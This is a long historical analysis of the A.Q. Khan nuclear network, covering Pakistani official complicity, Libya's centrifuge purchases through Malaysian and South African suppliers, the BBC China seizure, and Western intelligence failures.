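The letter is probably genuine, but it is weak evidence that the generals took money. Khan said the payments went through him, so Jon may have known only what Khan told him. Khan also had a grievance against Karamat, the army chief, who two months earlier had put KRL's rival, the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of the country's first nuclear tests. If North Korea did need to bribe two generals, the sale was probably not yet government policy.

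The aircraft are harder to explain without military help. According to the letter, Khan could send an air force Boeing to North Korea. Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai, head of the military's nuclear secretariat, told reporters in 2008 that neither the army nor Musharraf had known of the transfer. But he conceded that it had "technically" happened while Musharraf was in power, according to AFP. Officers may have approved the flights as part of the missile trade without inspecting the crates. In that case, they would not have approved a nuclear sale, but Khan would have been able to get centrifuges through a Pakistani airport unchecked.

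### Who approved the sales

The Pakistani government has always maintained that Khan acted alone and for money. His wealth supports this. Anti-corruption investigators found that he had several expensive houses and $8 million in bank accounts, and suspected him of taking kickbacks from KRL's suppliers. His offer to Iraq also supports the government's account. In October 1990, weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait, an intermediary acting for Khan offered Iraqi intelligence a bomb design and help with enrichment. Pakistan was sending troops to join the coalition against Iraq at the time, so its government is unlikely to have approved the offer. Pollack suggests that India may have been the network's unidentified fourth customer, which no Pakistani leader would have allowed. His main published clue, that Indian centrifuges resemble Pakistan's, is thin evidence.

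The case for official approval is strongest for the dealings with North Korea, because the Pakistani state had something to gain from them. Pakistan's army wanted missiles, and KRL's work on both missiles and centrifuges brought the same North Koreans there for years. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* (2005), Paul Leventhal of the Nuclear Control Institute says it "borders on the incredible" that the military leadership did not know. This argument rests on how Pakistan was governed, though, and no signed order has come to light.

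A third explanation is that Pakistan's leaders had given Khan so much freedom that he hardly needed permission. Benazir Bhutto's father, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, gave him sole control of enrichment in 1976. Krepon (2012) recounts in *The Battle of the Khans* that General Zia ul-Haq, who overthrew him, then played KRL and the atomic energy commission off against each other. On 14 May 1998 a KRL official visited the commission and asked for two bombs to test, speaking with such authority that people there wrongly thought the government had chosen KRL. Someone who could attempt that could probably also persuade an air force officer that a cargo had approval. Musharraf said that the programme could succeed only with "total autonomy".

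The evidence differs from one customer to another. The details below come mostly from Pollack and Albright and Hinderstein.

| Customer | What the sellers wanted | Signs of official approval | Signs of a private deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | A few million dollars | Khan said that a top general had asked for it | Khan split the money with foreign partners |
| North Korea | Missiles and missile technology | Military visits, aircraft, alleged payments to generals | ISI hostility, if the 1998 letter is genuine |
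| Libya | Money | Khan's word | The network had parts made abroad, where KRL's staff would not notice |
| Iraq (offer only) | $150 million | None known | The offer ran against Pakistan's policy |

The third explanation fits most of the evidence. Some senior officers probably knew that nuclear equipment was going to North Korea and let it happen, in exchange for missiles or money, or because they did not want to confront Khan. The sale to Libya looks like private business. The Iran case falls somewhere between the two, and Khan's claim about the general is too self-serving to settle how far the state was involved.

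### What Pakistan changed

Musharraf's government started to take control of the laboratories before the scandal. In February 2000 it announced a National Command Authority, a committee of senior ministers and officers responsible for nuclear weapons. Kidwai's office, the Strategic Plans Division, became its secretariat and took over supervising the laboratories' security and spending. Musharraf did not confront Khan over the corruption findings, but in March 2001 he declined to renew Khan's contract as head of KRL and made him a presidential adviser.

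These measures did not stop the trade at once. If the shipment Khan described left after February 2000, it left under the new authority. The Libyan deal also continued after Khan lost control of KRL, because most of the work was already happening abroad.

In September 2004, seven months after Khan's confession, Pakistan passed an export control law with prison terms of up to 14 years for unlicensed exports of nuclear goods and technology. The law also applies to Pakistani citizens abroad. The government published a list of controlled items in 2005 and set up a licensing division in the foreign ministry in 2007. A scientist would now find it much harder to run a laboratory as Khan ran KRL, but the officers and ministers who control the system could still approve a secret sale.

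### Why nobody could settle the question

Pakistan never let foreign investigators question Khan in person. It allowed the IAEA to send him written questions, but inspectors could not challenge his answers or watch him respond to a document. An American inquiry into the alleged payments ended without a conclusion in about 2005, partly because investigators could not question Khan directly. Foreign governments instead received a summary from the ISI, which was reporting on a case in which its own army was a suspect. Arms Control Wonk's *AQ Khan Documents* (2011) calls the summary revealing for its "many ommissions and elisions".

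Feroz Hassan Khan, a former officer of the Strategic Plans Division, later interviewed Musharraf, Kidwai and other generals for his history of the programme, *Eating Grass* (2012). A review published by the Arms Control Association warns that some of them are "not always reliable witnesses". Kidwai said in 2008 that he could present his evidence about the network to a court or parliamentary committee in closed session. A.Q. Khan died in 2021. The Pakistani government would hold any cargo records and military orders that could show who cleared the flights to North Korea.

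## Libya: a complete enrichment plant ordered through intermediaries

Iran and North Korea used what they bought from Khan to start their own industries. Libya had too few engineers for that, so it ordered a whole enrichment plant, with piping, power supplies and a workshop for making spare parts. Khan and his partners could not take that much equipment from KRL, so they had to act as contractors and hired factories in several countries to make it.

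The fullest account of the purchases is the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), the agency's final report on Libya. By then Libya had given up its programme, let inspectors interview its scientists and told them what it had paid. But Libya had few papers from the 1980s and early 1990s, so the IAEA worded its conclusions according to the strength of the evidence. It called a Libyan statement "consistent" with its findings if other evidence supported it, and "not inconsistent" if there was too little evidence to check it properly but nothing credible contradicted it. The IAEA called Libya's account of its largest centrifuge order "consistent", but its account of its early dealings with Khan only "not inconsistent".

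### Two false starts

Khan first offered Libya centrifuges in January 1984, at a meeting with a senior Libyan official. He described the ways to obtain nuclear material and the people and industry each would require. The official thought Libya lacked both, and the government turned the offer down. A foreign expert was already helping Libyan technicians build their own centrifuge, but when he left in 1992, they still had not made one that worked.

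Talks resumed in late 1989 and led to a deal in January 1991 for the L-1, the centrifuge Pakistan called the P-1. Libya received drawings and some components but no complete centrifuges, and its officials felt they had overpaid. The next year the UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Libya over the bombing of two airliners. Much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai, and some of it ended up in Iran.

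Libya left these dealings out of the history it gave the IAEA in December 2003. It admitted them only after members of the network had described them to the agency, according to Crail's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*. Crail saw no sign that Libya was trying to keep a weapons capability. But the omission means that the account of the early years comes from a buyer and sellers who had all withheld information before.

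### The order for 10,000 centrifuges

Libya went back to the network in 1995. Two years later it received 20 assembled L-1s and most of the parts for 200 more. Its engineers had a single machine running successfully by October 2000 and then began to install three cascades, of 9, 19 and 64 machines. In April 2002, before they had finished any of them, the government moved the equipment to another site for security reasons. Libya says it never put uranium into the machines. Inspectors found particles of enriched uranium on some of them, but after a comparison with components from Pakistan, the IAEA concluded that the contamination had arrived with the equipment.

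By then Libya wanted a better centrifuge, and in September 2000 it received two samples of the L-2, Pakistan's P-2. It ordered 5,000 of them, then raised the order to 10,000 and added all the supporting equipment. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, estimated that such a plant could enrich enough uranium for roughly ten bombs a year. L-2 parts began arriving in large numbers in December 2002.

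| Item | Ordered or agreed | What had reached Libya by the end of 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| L-1 centrifuges | Part of the 1991 deal; ordered again after 1995 | 20 assembled; most parts for 200 more |
| L-2 centrifuges | 10,000 | Two samples and a large number of parts, but no rotating parts |
| Equipment to feed, connect and empty the cascades | A full set | Not the main system, which was still in South Africa |
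| UF6 | 20 tonnes | About 2 tonnes |
| Machine workshop | One, to make centrifuge parts | Delivered in late 2001 |

The missing rotating parts mattered most because the rotor is the hardest part of an L-2 centrifuge to make. Without rotors, Libya could not enrich uranium, even though it had thousands of housings and fittings.

Libya was also short of uranium hexafluoride (UF6) gas. It received two small cylinders and one large one. According to the IAEA's May 2004 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, one of the small cylinders held depleted uranium, which is useless as feed for a bomb programme. The natural uranium in the other two would have supplied about a fifth of what one bomb requires. Even the full 20 tonnes would have supplied 10,000 centrifuges for only about three months.

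Between 1978 and 1981, Libya imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate from Niger, enough to feed the planned enrichment plant for more than 25 years if it were converted to UF6. Libya could not convert it, because the conversion plant it had bought from a Japanese company in the 1980s came without assembly instructions or the section for making UF6. In 1995 Libyan scientists asked the government to buy the missing equipment, but it never did, which left Libya with no lasting way to feed the enrichment plant the network was building.

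Nobody has established where the UF6 came from. B.S.A. Tahir, the network's organiser in Dubai, recalled Khan telling him that the material was flown from Pakistan in about 2001. The IAEA compared its impurities with those in historical samples and found no match. The Arms Control Association's 2004 news report *IAEA* quotes an agency official as having "uncorroborated information" that North Korea was the source.

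### Khan's drawings and Tahir's orders

The IAEA concluded that the centrifuge know-how came from a single source, while intermediaries arranged the equipment and hired manufacturers in other countries. That source was Khan, who provided the sample machines and two compact discs containing full sets of drawings for the L-1 and L-2, with instructions for assembly and testing. Libya also had a promotional film about the work of a nuclear laboratory in the supplier country, evidently KRL.

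Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan, used the drawings to place orders. Much of what investigators know about him comes from his own statements in custody, which Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) summarised in a press release. In 1985 he took over his family's trading company in Dubai and won contracts to sell air-conditioning equipment to KRL, where he met Khan. In 1994 or 1995 Khan asked him to ship two containers of used centrifuges to Iran. The Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, which arrived in two briefcases at the flat Khan used in Dubai.

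Tahir accompanied Khan to meetings with Mohamad Matuq Mohamad, the head of Libya's programme, in Istanbul, Casablanca and Dubai. Tahir then found the workshops, paid them and arranged the shipping. He later told German investigators that he had handled $85 million of Libyan money, according to the Mail & Guardian's *SA's nuclear bazaar* (2006). The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* puts the network's total sales to Libya at $100 million over ten years.

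Tahir described the network as loose, with no rigid hierarchy and no deputy head. He had an interest in describing it this way, since he was the obvious candidate for deputy. But his description also fits what is known of the European suppliers, who had their own companies and in some cases had known Khan since his years in the Netherlands. They could work for Khan, for each other or for another customer. On the Libyan contract, however, most of the money and delivery instructions went through Tahir, and few others could have seen the whole project.

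### The factory in Malaysia

In 2001 Tahir considered having parts made in Turkey, then took the work to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE) in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur. The company had about 30 permanent staff and machined parts for cars and other equipment. Tahir told SCOPE he wanted components for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit, or $3.4 million.

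He also sent Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer, as a consultant. Tinner's father had done business with Khan since the 1980s. Tinner chose the machines and supervised the work. Each time the staff finished a component, he took back the drawing and deleted the copies on the factory's computer, saying he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took the computer's hard disk and his personnel file with him.

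SCOPE made only parts that stay still while the rotor spins. These parts made up 15% of the components meant for Libya, by Albright and Hinderstein's count. Police showed photographs of the parts to specialists at Malaysia's atomic licensing board and its nuclear research institute, who could not say with confidence what they were for. The board wrote that they could belong to "many possible mechanical device or devices" and that nobody could tell which without seeing much more of the assembly.

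The police concluded that SCOPE's managers had known nothing about centrifuges. They had some reason to be lenient, because the prime minister's son co-owned the company, as the Mail & Guardian noted. They also argued at length in their report that Malaysia broke no rules and that most of the culprits were European. But they were probably right about the managers, because Tinner would hardly have needed to collect drawings and wipe files if the people around him had known what the work was for.

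### The piping from South Africa

Tahir ordered the piping and gas-handling equipment for the cascades in South Africa, where engineers who had worked on the apartheid government's nuclear weapons programme now ran private firms.

Gerhard Wisser, a German who managed an engineering company near Johannesburg, told police that Tahir approached him over dinner in Dubai in late 1999. Tahir asked about "certain pipe work systems" for a client he did not name, and said they were for a refinery. Gotthard Lerch, an old friend of Wisser's who had sold vacuum equipment to Pakistan, was also at the dinner. Wisser no longer made piping, but Tahir promised him a commission of about $1 million to find someone who did. Wisser, who was in the middle of an expensive divorce, brought in Johan Meyer, the owner of a firm called Tradefin.

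Meyer's workers spent about three years building a two-storey steel structure in an open part of the factory. The first drawings from Pakistan were so poor that Meyer complained about them, and he called the stack of paper "the beast". Wisser lent him an engineer, Daniel Geiges, to correct them. After testing the system, which weighed about 200 tons, the workers took it apart and packed it into 11 freight containers in the order the customer would need to open them.

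Accounts differ on how many centrifuges the supporting equipment would serve. The Los Angeles Times reported 1,000 in 2004, while the South African charge sheet gives 5,832. Libyan engineers told the IAEA that on a training visit to another African country, evidently South Africa, they had studied a full set of equipment for 10,000. The charge sheet is probably the best guide, because prosecutors had the seized equipment and Meyer's help in understanding it.

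### Who knew what they were making

The South Africans knew far more than the Malaysians. Meyer admitted in a sworn statement that he knew the system was for a nuclear plant. His lawyer said Meyer did not know which country had ordered it. Tahir had refused to meet him, and nobody answered his written questions about the customer. In 2003, shortly after two Arab visitors spent a week inspecting the system, Meyer told Wisser in alarm that a payment had come from Libya.

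Wisser first told police that he thought the equipment was for purifying water. Deutsche Welle later reported that he and Geiges had soon realised the drawings showed an enrichment plant, and that Wisser said he had believed until mid-2003 that the customer was Pakistan. In 2007 he pleaded guilty to manufacturing systems for the Libyan plant, according to the South African Council for the Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction's *Conviction of Mr G Wisser for contraventions of nuclear control regulations* (2007). Dawn reported that German prosecutors alleged that Lerch had arranged the South African contracts and that everyone they named had known about Libya.

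| Task | Where | What the people there knew |
|---|---|---|
| Designs and sample machines | Pakistan | Khan knew the customer and the purpose |
| Orders, payments and shipping | Dubai | Tahir knew both |
| Fixed aluminium parts | Malaysia | Tinner knew they were for centrifuges; the managers probably did not |
| Piping and gas-handling systems | South Africa | Meyer knew they were for enrichment, but perhaps not for which country |
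| Motors and power supplies | Turkey | Unclear |
| Machine tools for Libya's own workshop | Spain and Italy, among others | Many makers probably saw an ordinary sale |

People guarding a secret had reason to tell suppliers as little as possible. Withholding details also made suppliers cheaper and easier to find, because an ordinary machine shop charges an ordinary price for aluminium parts.

### Why no single export gave the plan away

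The IAEA traced the components and equipment to entities in 13 countries: Germany, Italy, Japan, Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Korea, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The network's operations for all its customers spanned more than 30 countries, according to the IAEA.

Goods generally went first to Dubai with a false end-user certificate, a document naming the supposed final customer, and were repacked there and sent on to Libya. Dubai's free zone checked little of what passed through it, and some items went through more than once. SCOPE's records show four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003, all to a trading company in Dubai. For the South African system, the sellers drew up a contract for "high purification water treatment plants" in Jordan and planned to ship the system through Mozambique.

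Albright (2006) told the US Congress how the network made and moved one part. Urs Tinner hired a trading company in Singapore to order the raw material. An unsuspecting Swiss firm turned it into a component, which the Tinners sent to Turkey. There, a member of the network built it into a motor assembly and shipped it to Dubai. The assembly then left Dubai for Libya. A customs officer in Singapore, Switzerland or Turkey who opened a shipment would have seen metal or a machine part going to an unremarkable buyer.

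Export controls failed in different ways in different countries. Malaysia was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and its police found no national law that covered the parts SCOPE had made. The aluminium from Singapore needed no licence. South Africa and Turkey belonged to the group, but in one respect this made things worse because, as Albright and Hinderstein point out, companies in member states could buy sensitive goods from other members with almost no checks on how the goods would be used.

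A catch-all export control would have covered Meyer but probably not SCOPE's managers, who believed Tahir's story. Someone could recognize the purpose of the Malaysian parts only by comparing them with the Turkish motors or the South African piping, and no export office could see all three.

### The rotors nobody could make

This method of buying worked badly for the rotors. The network first planned to make them at Tradefin and shipped a specialised machine tool there in late 2000. Meyer's lawyer said the right steel was not available in South Africa. Albright and Hinderstein say Tradefin tried to make the rotors and failed. The machine went back to Dubai in December 2001, and American investigators later found it in Libya.

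According to the police, SCOPE had neither the equipment nor the knowledge to make rotating parts, so it could not have solved the problem. Albright and Hinderstein suggest that Libya may have decided to make components itself in Workshop 1001, which it had bought from the network. The machine's journey fits this. If Libya did so, it had taken over the hardest job in the project from experienced South African engineers without ever having built a working centrifuge.

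Some rotors may have existed elsewhere. In 2004 Libyan officials said that some components they had ordered never arrived. An American official told the Arms Control Association that the sellers might have cheated Libya, that the goods might have gone back to the suppliers, or that another buyer might have them.

### The bomb documents

In late 2001 or early 2002 the network gave Libya papers on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. *Libyan Arms Designs Traced Back to China* (Warrick and Slevin, 2004) reports that Libya handed them over in two white shopping bags from Good Looks Tailor, a clothes shop in Islamabad. One bag held drawings and the other instructions. Some pages were clean and printed, others handwritten and dirty, and many were copies of copies.

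The main documents were in English, but a few of the others contained Chinese text. Officials who had seen them thought the design resembled a weapon that China had tested in the 1960s. The papers included dated notes that Pakistanis had taken at lectures by named Chinese weapons experts in the early 1980s. According to Albright and Hinderstein, the note-takers made fun of a rival programme under Munir Khan, the head of Pakistan's atomic energy commission. This suggests that they worked for A.Q. Khan.

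American officials had suspected this Chinese help for 20 years. In 1982 Chinese diplomats would not give them a clear answer, and the next year State Department analysts concluded that China was helping Pakistan produce bomb material and possibly design weapons. Until the Libyan papers surfaced, no public evidence had conclusively linked China to the Pakistani programme, according to the National Security Archive (2004). The papers do not show that China was involved in the sale to Libya. A State Department official told The Washington Times (2008) that Libya had got them from Khan's suppliers.

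In an account that Fox News published, Khan said that he had kept drawings, including drawings of "the device", in a flat in Dubai for discussions with suppliers. He blamed his subordinate Farouq, who had also attended the 1987 meeting with Iran, for giving copies to the Libyans. This would explain the poor quality of the copies. Khan was also admitting that he had kept bomb drawings abroad in a place to which his business partners had access.

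A few important parts of the design were missing. Some investigators thought the network was holding them back until Libya paid more. Others thought the whole set of papers was a free extra for a customer who was spending so much on centrifuges. Libyan scientists said they had not studied the papers closely and had not noticed anything missing.

The IAEA called this lack of interest "surprising", given how much Libya was spending on enrichment. Its inspectors visited universities, military workshops and missile plants to see whether anyone had used the documents, and by 2008 they had found no sign of weapons work. Libya had no missile able to carry the weapon and no enriched uranium to put in it, so its officials may have put the papers aside until they needed them. Inspectors could not rule out that Libya had received other material, and members of the network turned out to hold more recent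 weapons information, much of it electronic.

### The BBC China

American and British intelligence had been watching the network for some time when Tahir sent five containers of SCOPE's parts from Dubai on a German-owned ship, the BBC China. An American satellite tracked the ship out of the Suez Canal. The German and Italian authorities had the ship diverted to Taranto in southern Italy, where officials unloaded the containers on 4 October 2003. The containers held wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo, which were filled with thousands of aluminium parts, including outer casings for 2,208 centrifuges.

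The search missed another container of L-2 parts, which stayed on the ship and arrived in Libya in March 2004. Libya reported it to the IAEA. It probably held the parts from Turkey, which Albright says American intelligence did not know were on board. Tahir said that two weeks after the seizure he sent electrical equipment from a Turkish supplier to Libya through Dubai without any trouble.

Intelligence agencies also seem to have known little about South Africa. In December 2003, after finding the machine tool in Libya, the United States asked the South African government to look into Tradefin. In the meantime, Wisser had sent Meyer a text message: "The bird must be destroyed, feathers and all." Meyer refused to destroy the equipment, which his lawyer said he considered a work of art. The equipment was still in the factory when police raided the site in September 2004.

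### Why Libya gave up

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. By early March 2004 the United States had removed the centrifuges and related equipment. The IAEA's board found that Libya had broken its safeguards agreement but reported this to the Security Council "for information purposes only", because Libya was cooperating.

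The process began before the seizure. According to Gertz (2004), Musa Kusa, the head of Libya's spy agency, approached British intelligence in March 2003 with an offer from Muammar Gaddafi, the country's leader. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq that month. Salama, in *Was Libyan WMD Disarmament a Significant Success for Nonproliferation?*, counts nine months of secret negotiations before the announcement, and *A Case for Clandestine Diplomacy* traces covert contacts between the three governments back to the late 1990s.

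Libya had a strong reason to make a deal. In September 2003 the Security Council lifted its sanctions after Libya accepted responsibility for the airliner bombings and agreed to pay compensation. The United States kept its own sanctions, citing Libya's weapons programmes among its reasons, according to the Arms Control Association. Giving up those programmes was the obvious way to get the US sanctions lifted. Gaddafi was also not giving up much. The Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* describes Libya's nuclear effort as a "failing program".

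But Libya kept buying during the talks. Visitors came to inspect the South African equipment in May 2003, two months after Kusa's approach, and SCOPE sent its last shipment that August. Few people can have known about the talks, so the programme's managers may have carried on because nobody told them to stop. But Gaddafi could have told them, and he seems to have been keeping both choices open.

By September the talks had slowed. Gaddafi had agreed in principle to let in British and American weapons experts, but his officials had not settled the details, and the American occupation of Iraq was running into trouble. Experts arrived within weeks of the seizure. Tobey (2017), in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, argues that intelligence persuaded the Libyans that they were unlikely to succeed against opponents who seemed to know everything. Tobey worked on the negotiations at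 the White House and wrote for a CIA journal, so he had some interest in crediting intelligence, but the timing supports his argument. The Libyans could not have known how much the agencies had missed in Turkey and South Africa.

Libya would probably have reached some agreement with Washington and London even if the centrifuge parts aboard the BBC China had not been seized. But it might have surrendered its chemical weapons and kept quiet about the centrifuges it had hidden from inspectors for years. Once the parts were in an Italian warehouse, Libya could hardly deny having an enrichment programme. The seizure probably made the deal quicker and more complete, although Libya's wish for better relations with the United States came first.

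### How close Libya came to a working plant

Albright and Hinderstein estimated in 2005 that Libya could have put the plant together in four or five years if nobody had exposed the network. Their estimate was reasonable because the designs had already worked in Pakistan, most of the equipment existed or was on order, and the sellers had promised technical help during assembly and operation.

Libya's record with the simpler L-1 suggests it would have taken longer. After receiving 20 assembled L-1s, its engineers needed about three years to get one running. In the next year and a half, they did not finish even a nine-machine cascade. Foreign instructors had taught them welding, gas handling and computerised machining, but had given them no practice assembling or running centrifuges. When inspectors arrived in January 2004, the L-2 parts were still in their boxes. If all 220 L-1s had worked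 perfectly at 2 SWU a year each, they would have needed more than 12 years to enrich enough uranium for one bomb.

Libya's programme failed repeatedly over three decades, while Iraq's came close to producing a weapon, according to Braut-Hegghammer's *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016). The Wilson Center's summary of her research, *Unclear Physics*, attributes much of the difference to how capable each state was.

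Libya was probably at least a decade from making its own bomb material, and might never have managed it alone. It might have done so in four or five years, but only if the network had found someone to make the rotors, secured a regular supply of UF6 and sent its own people to run the plant. The network had promised to send the people, but in four years of trying it had not found a rotor maker or a regular source of UF6.

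## What Western governments knew and why they did not stop Khan

Western governments stopped the ship BBC China in October 2003, 28 years after the Dutch first took Khan off secret work. There are three competing explanations for why nobody stopped him sooner. Governments may not have known enough, they may have preferred to watch him and learn more, or they may have known enough but cared more about something else. Officials tend to favour the second explanation because it makes their inaction look skilful.

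### The Dutch decisions of 1975 and 1986

In 1975 a security officer at the Dutch economics ministry had Khan moved away from the centrifuge project. Piet Hein Donner, the justice minister, told the lower house of the Dutch parliament in January 2006 that officials then made a limited inquiry and found no grounds for going further. They could have put Khan under surveillance or warned Britain and West Germany that he had seen their secrets. Instead he kept his job at FDO until he left for Pakistan in December 1975.

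Ruud Lubbers, economics minister in 1975, gave another explanation on Dutch radio in August 2005. He said American intelligence had wanted the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could follow him and learn more. According to Expatica's report on the interview, *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005), Lubbers discussed the case with American officials, who suggested that blocking Khan's access to URENCO would be enough.

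Lubbers said the same thing had happened in the mid-1980s, when he was prime minister. An appeal court had overturned Khan's conviction because the summons had gone to the wrong address. The Dutch had to decide whether to retry him, and in 1986 they closed the case. The Netherlands was then arguing over whether to accept American medium-range missiles, and Lubbers said he had thought the final word lay "not in The Hague but in Washington", Dawn reported.

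Lubbers's claim mixes memory with guesswork. The fuller quotation in Rediff (2005) begins with "I think" and goes on to describe what American agencies commonly do. But he also said that the BVD, the Dutch security service, had asked his ministry not to act, which sounds more like a memory. Others had made the accusation before him. Stop Wapenhandel's *Dutch government withholds crucial information* (2005) cites a New York Times report of December 2004 that the CIA had twice held the Dutch back. The newspaper placed the first occasion in the late 1970s, after Khan had left the Netherlands.

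In Dawn's *US plays down A.Q. Khan report*, a US State Department spokesman declines to comment on "events long in the past". In February 2005, the Dutch government had denied any CIA role, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, and Donner repeated the denial in the 2006 debate. He said that the transcript showed Lubbers speaking hypothetically, that intelligence services did not usually call on economics ministers, and that the prosecution was already under way when Lubbers became prime minister.

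Donner was right about the "I think", but his other two points are weak. Lubbers's ministry was responsible for the centrifuge project, and its own security officer had acted against Khan, so Lubbers was an obvious person to consult. A prosecution was under way in 1982, but that has no bearing on why the Dutch dropped it in 1986. The interior minister, Johan Remkes, was more careful. He said the security service knew of no American request to let Khan go. He would not rule out that it had discussed Khan with foreign services, and he refused to be more specific when Farah Karimi asked about the CIA.

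Dawn reported that Anita Leeser, the judge who had sentenced Khan, thought someone might have lost his missing court file at the CIA's request. Donner said clerks had probably destroyed it in the 1990s under rules dating from 1937, and that they kept no record at the time of what they destroyed. He added that a criminal file was the last place where anyone would note the involvement of a foreign intelligence service. If so, the file's loss is poor evidence for or against CIA involvement.

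The official reasons can explain the inaction without CIA involvement, at least for 1975. Dutch prosecutors needed firm evidence of a crime, and Donner said they began to get it only in 1979, when Pakistan's enrichment project became known. For 1986, he argued that Pakistan would never extradite Khan and that a new summons might go astray again. This is less convincing, because Khan kept visiting the Netherlands. Krista van Velzen, a Socialist member, told parliament that he had returned several times, sometimes with official permission. Argos found that the head of the BVD, Arthur Docters van Leeuwen, had approved at least one visit. A security service that lets in a man like Khan presumably hopes to learn something from him, so this approval is better evidence of a preference for watching him than anything Lubbers said. But Docters van Leeuwen took over the BVD only at the end of the 1980s,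 so his decision is weak evidence about 1975.

American records make Lubbers's account of 1975 hard to believe. If the CIA let Khan go in order to follow him, it learned almost nothing. In December 1975, the month he left, American intelligence estimated that Pakistan could have a bomb by 1978 and assumed it would use plutonium. CIA analysts were still ignoring enrichment more than two years later. Perhaps the Dutch mentioned Khan to the Americans in 1975, the Americans were content to see him moved, and Lubbers remembered this 30 years later as a request. If there was a request, the reasoning behind it was poor, because Khan had no network to uncover in 1975 and the Dutch would have risked very little by arresting him.

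### The late discovery of Kahuta

In August 1974, three months after India's nuclear test, American intelligence agencies expected Pakistan to press ahead with a weapon. They knew that a country could in theory use centrifuges to enrich uranium secretly, but thought it "highly unlikely" that one could do so without giving some sign. According to the National Security Archive, they did not discuss whether the sign might come too late. The secrecy around centrifuges may have made them confident that the technology would not leak. China's first nuclear test, in 1964, should have made them warier, because they had expected a plutonium bomb and China tested a uranium one.

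American diplomats concentrated on a plutonium extraction plant that France had agreed to sell Pakistan. In September 1977 the United States quietly cut off development aid to Pakistan over the plant. On 26 April 1978, the month Khan's laboratory first enriched uranium, CIA analysts wrote that even a "very crude" Pakistani device was probably many years away.

France cancelled its contract in the summer, and on 2 October Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told Pakistan's foreign minister that aid could resume. Four days later Joseph Nye, a State Department official, told Senator John Glenn of signs that Pakistan was trying to acquire centrifuges.

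British officials had known about the inverter orders since at least 1977, but nobody has established when they told Washington. In January 1979 officials in Washington also found American intelligence from 1977 about Pakistan's attempts to import critical components, so the United States had held some of the evidence without understanding it. NonProArchive's *Pages 3-4 from FCO 96952* (2023) summarises a New York Times report from that April, which credits the discovery to several countries and mentions a Dutch engineer who shared information at an IAEA conference. According to Dawn, William Burr, the archivist who obtained many of these documents, told reporters that a 1978 report that might shed light on Khan's activities was missing from the American record and that he feared someone had destroyed it.

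Once officials understood what was happening, they reported it bluntly. In January 1979 the CIA judged that Pakistan had probably acquired all the designs, plans and expertise it needed to run a centrifuge plant. Arthur Hummel, the American ambassador, apparently showed Pakistan's president, General Zia, satellite photographs of Kahuta. Zia called the information "absolutely ridiculous" and said American experts could visit any site they liked. Hummel accepted, but the foreign ministry then withdrew the offer.

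Washington had few good choices left. Officials discussed the following:

- a $290 million package of military and economic aid, which its proposers called an "audacious buy-off"
- a security guarantee against India, which Hummel thought was the only thing likely to work
- an all-out international campaign against the programme, which the special envoy Gerard Smith wanted
- an agreement between India and Pakistan not to build nuclear weapons.

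Each option had an obvious flaw. Congress would not pay Pakistan to stop building a bomb, India would not sign an agreement, and European governments had little enthusiasm for pressuring Pakistan. Nobody seems to have thought Pakistan would give up the bomb without getting much in return. During talks in Pakistan in March 1979, Deputy Secretary Warren Christopher asked Thomas Thornton of the White House staff whether he would seek nuclear weapons if he were Pakistan's president. According to the notes, Thornton answered, "Yes, but I would be acting irrationally."

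The US government had little choice about cutting aid, because the Symington Amendment barred American aid to countries that imported enrichment technology without full safeguards. In January 1979 a White House committee decided against invoking the amendment because Pakistan was too important. By March the evidence was so plain that the State Department's legal adviser saw a clear violation, though he suggested not telling Pakistan at once, to gain time for a strategy. The government announced the suspension on 6 April. Officials saw no sign that it slowed Kahuta, and by September one arms control official admitted that "most of us are scratching our heads".

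Indian and American officials discussed the use of force against Pakistan's nuclear program. India's prime minister, Morarji Desai, told the American ambassador that if Pakistan tested a bomb or prepared to, he would act at once "to smash it". American officials discussed what they called the "brutal" possibility that another country might destroy Pakistan's plants, according to the National Security Archive's *New Documents Cite A. Q. Khan’s Lead Role in Pakistani “Shopping Expeditions”* (2021). A senior arms control official denied that the United States was actively considering any such plan.

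Before the autumn of 1978, Western governments failed to stop Khan mainly because they knew too little about his work. Their preference for watching him was only a small part of the reason. In November 1978, the CIA worried that diplomatic protests would show Pakistan how much the agency knew and expose its sources, but Washington sent the protests anyway.

### Afghanistan comes first

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and Pakistan became the route for American aid to the Afghan resistance. Within two weeks the US defence secretary, Harold Brown, told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that the United States would set the nuclear issue aside for the time being. The effort to block sales of parts continued, but by April 1980 the CIA had reported that Pakistani officials thought the United States was reconciled to a Pakistani bomb.

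President Reagan's administration went further in 1981, agreeing to a multi-billion-dollar aid package and the sale of F-16 fighters, and Congress waived the Symington Amendment for five years. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* reports that the State Department argued Pakistan wanted a bomb because it felt insecure, and that American weapons would make it feel safer. The department's own intelligence analysts had already written that Pakistan "will not give up this program". In practice the administration reduced its aim to preventing a nuclear test.

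In the spring of 1982 American officials learned that Pakistani agents were trying to buy metal hemispheres for nuclear explosives. Reagan secretly sent General Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to see Zia. On 4 July Walters told him that the United States had "incontrovertible intelligence" that Pakistan had given foreign purchasing agents designs for bomb parts so that they could have the parts made. Zia denied it. The next day he told Walters that the information must be right, but in his written reply to Reagan he called it a "total fabrication". Walters concluded that Zia either did not know the facts or was the "most superb and patriotic liar" he had ever met.

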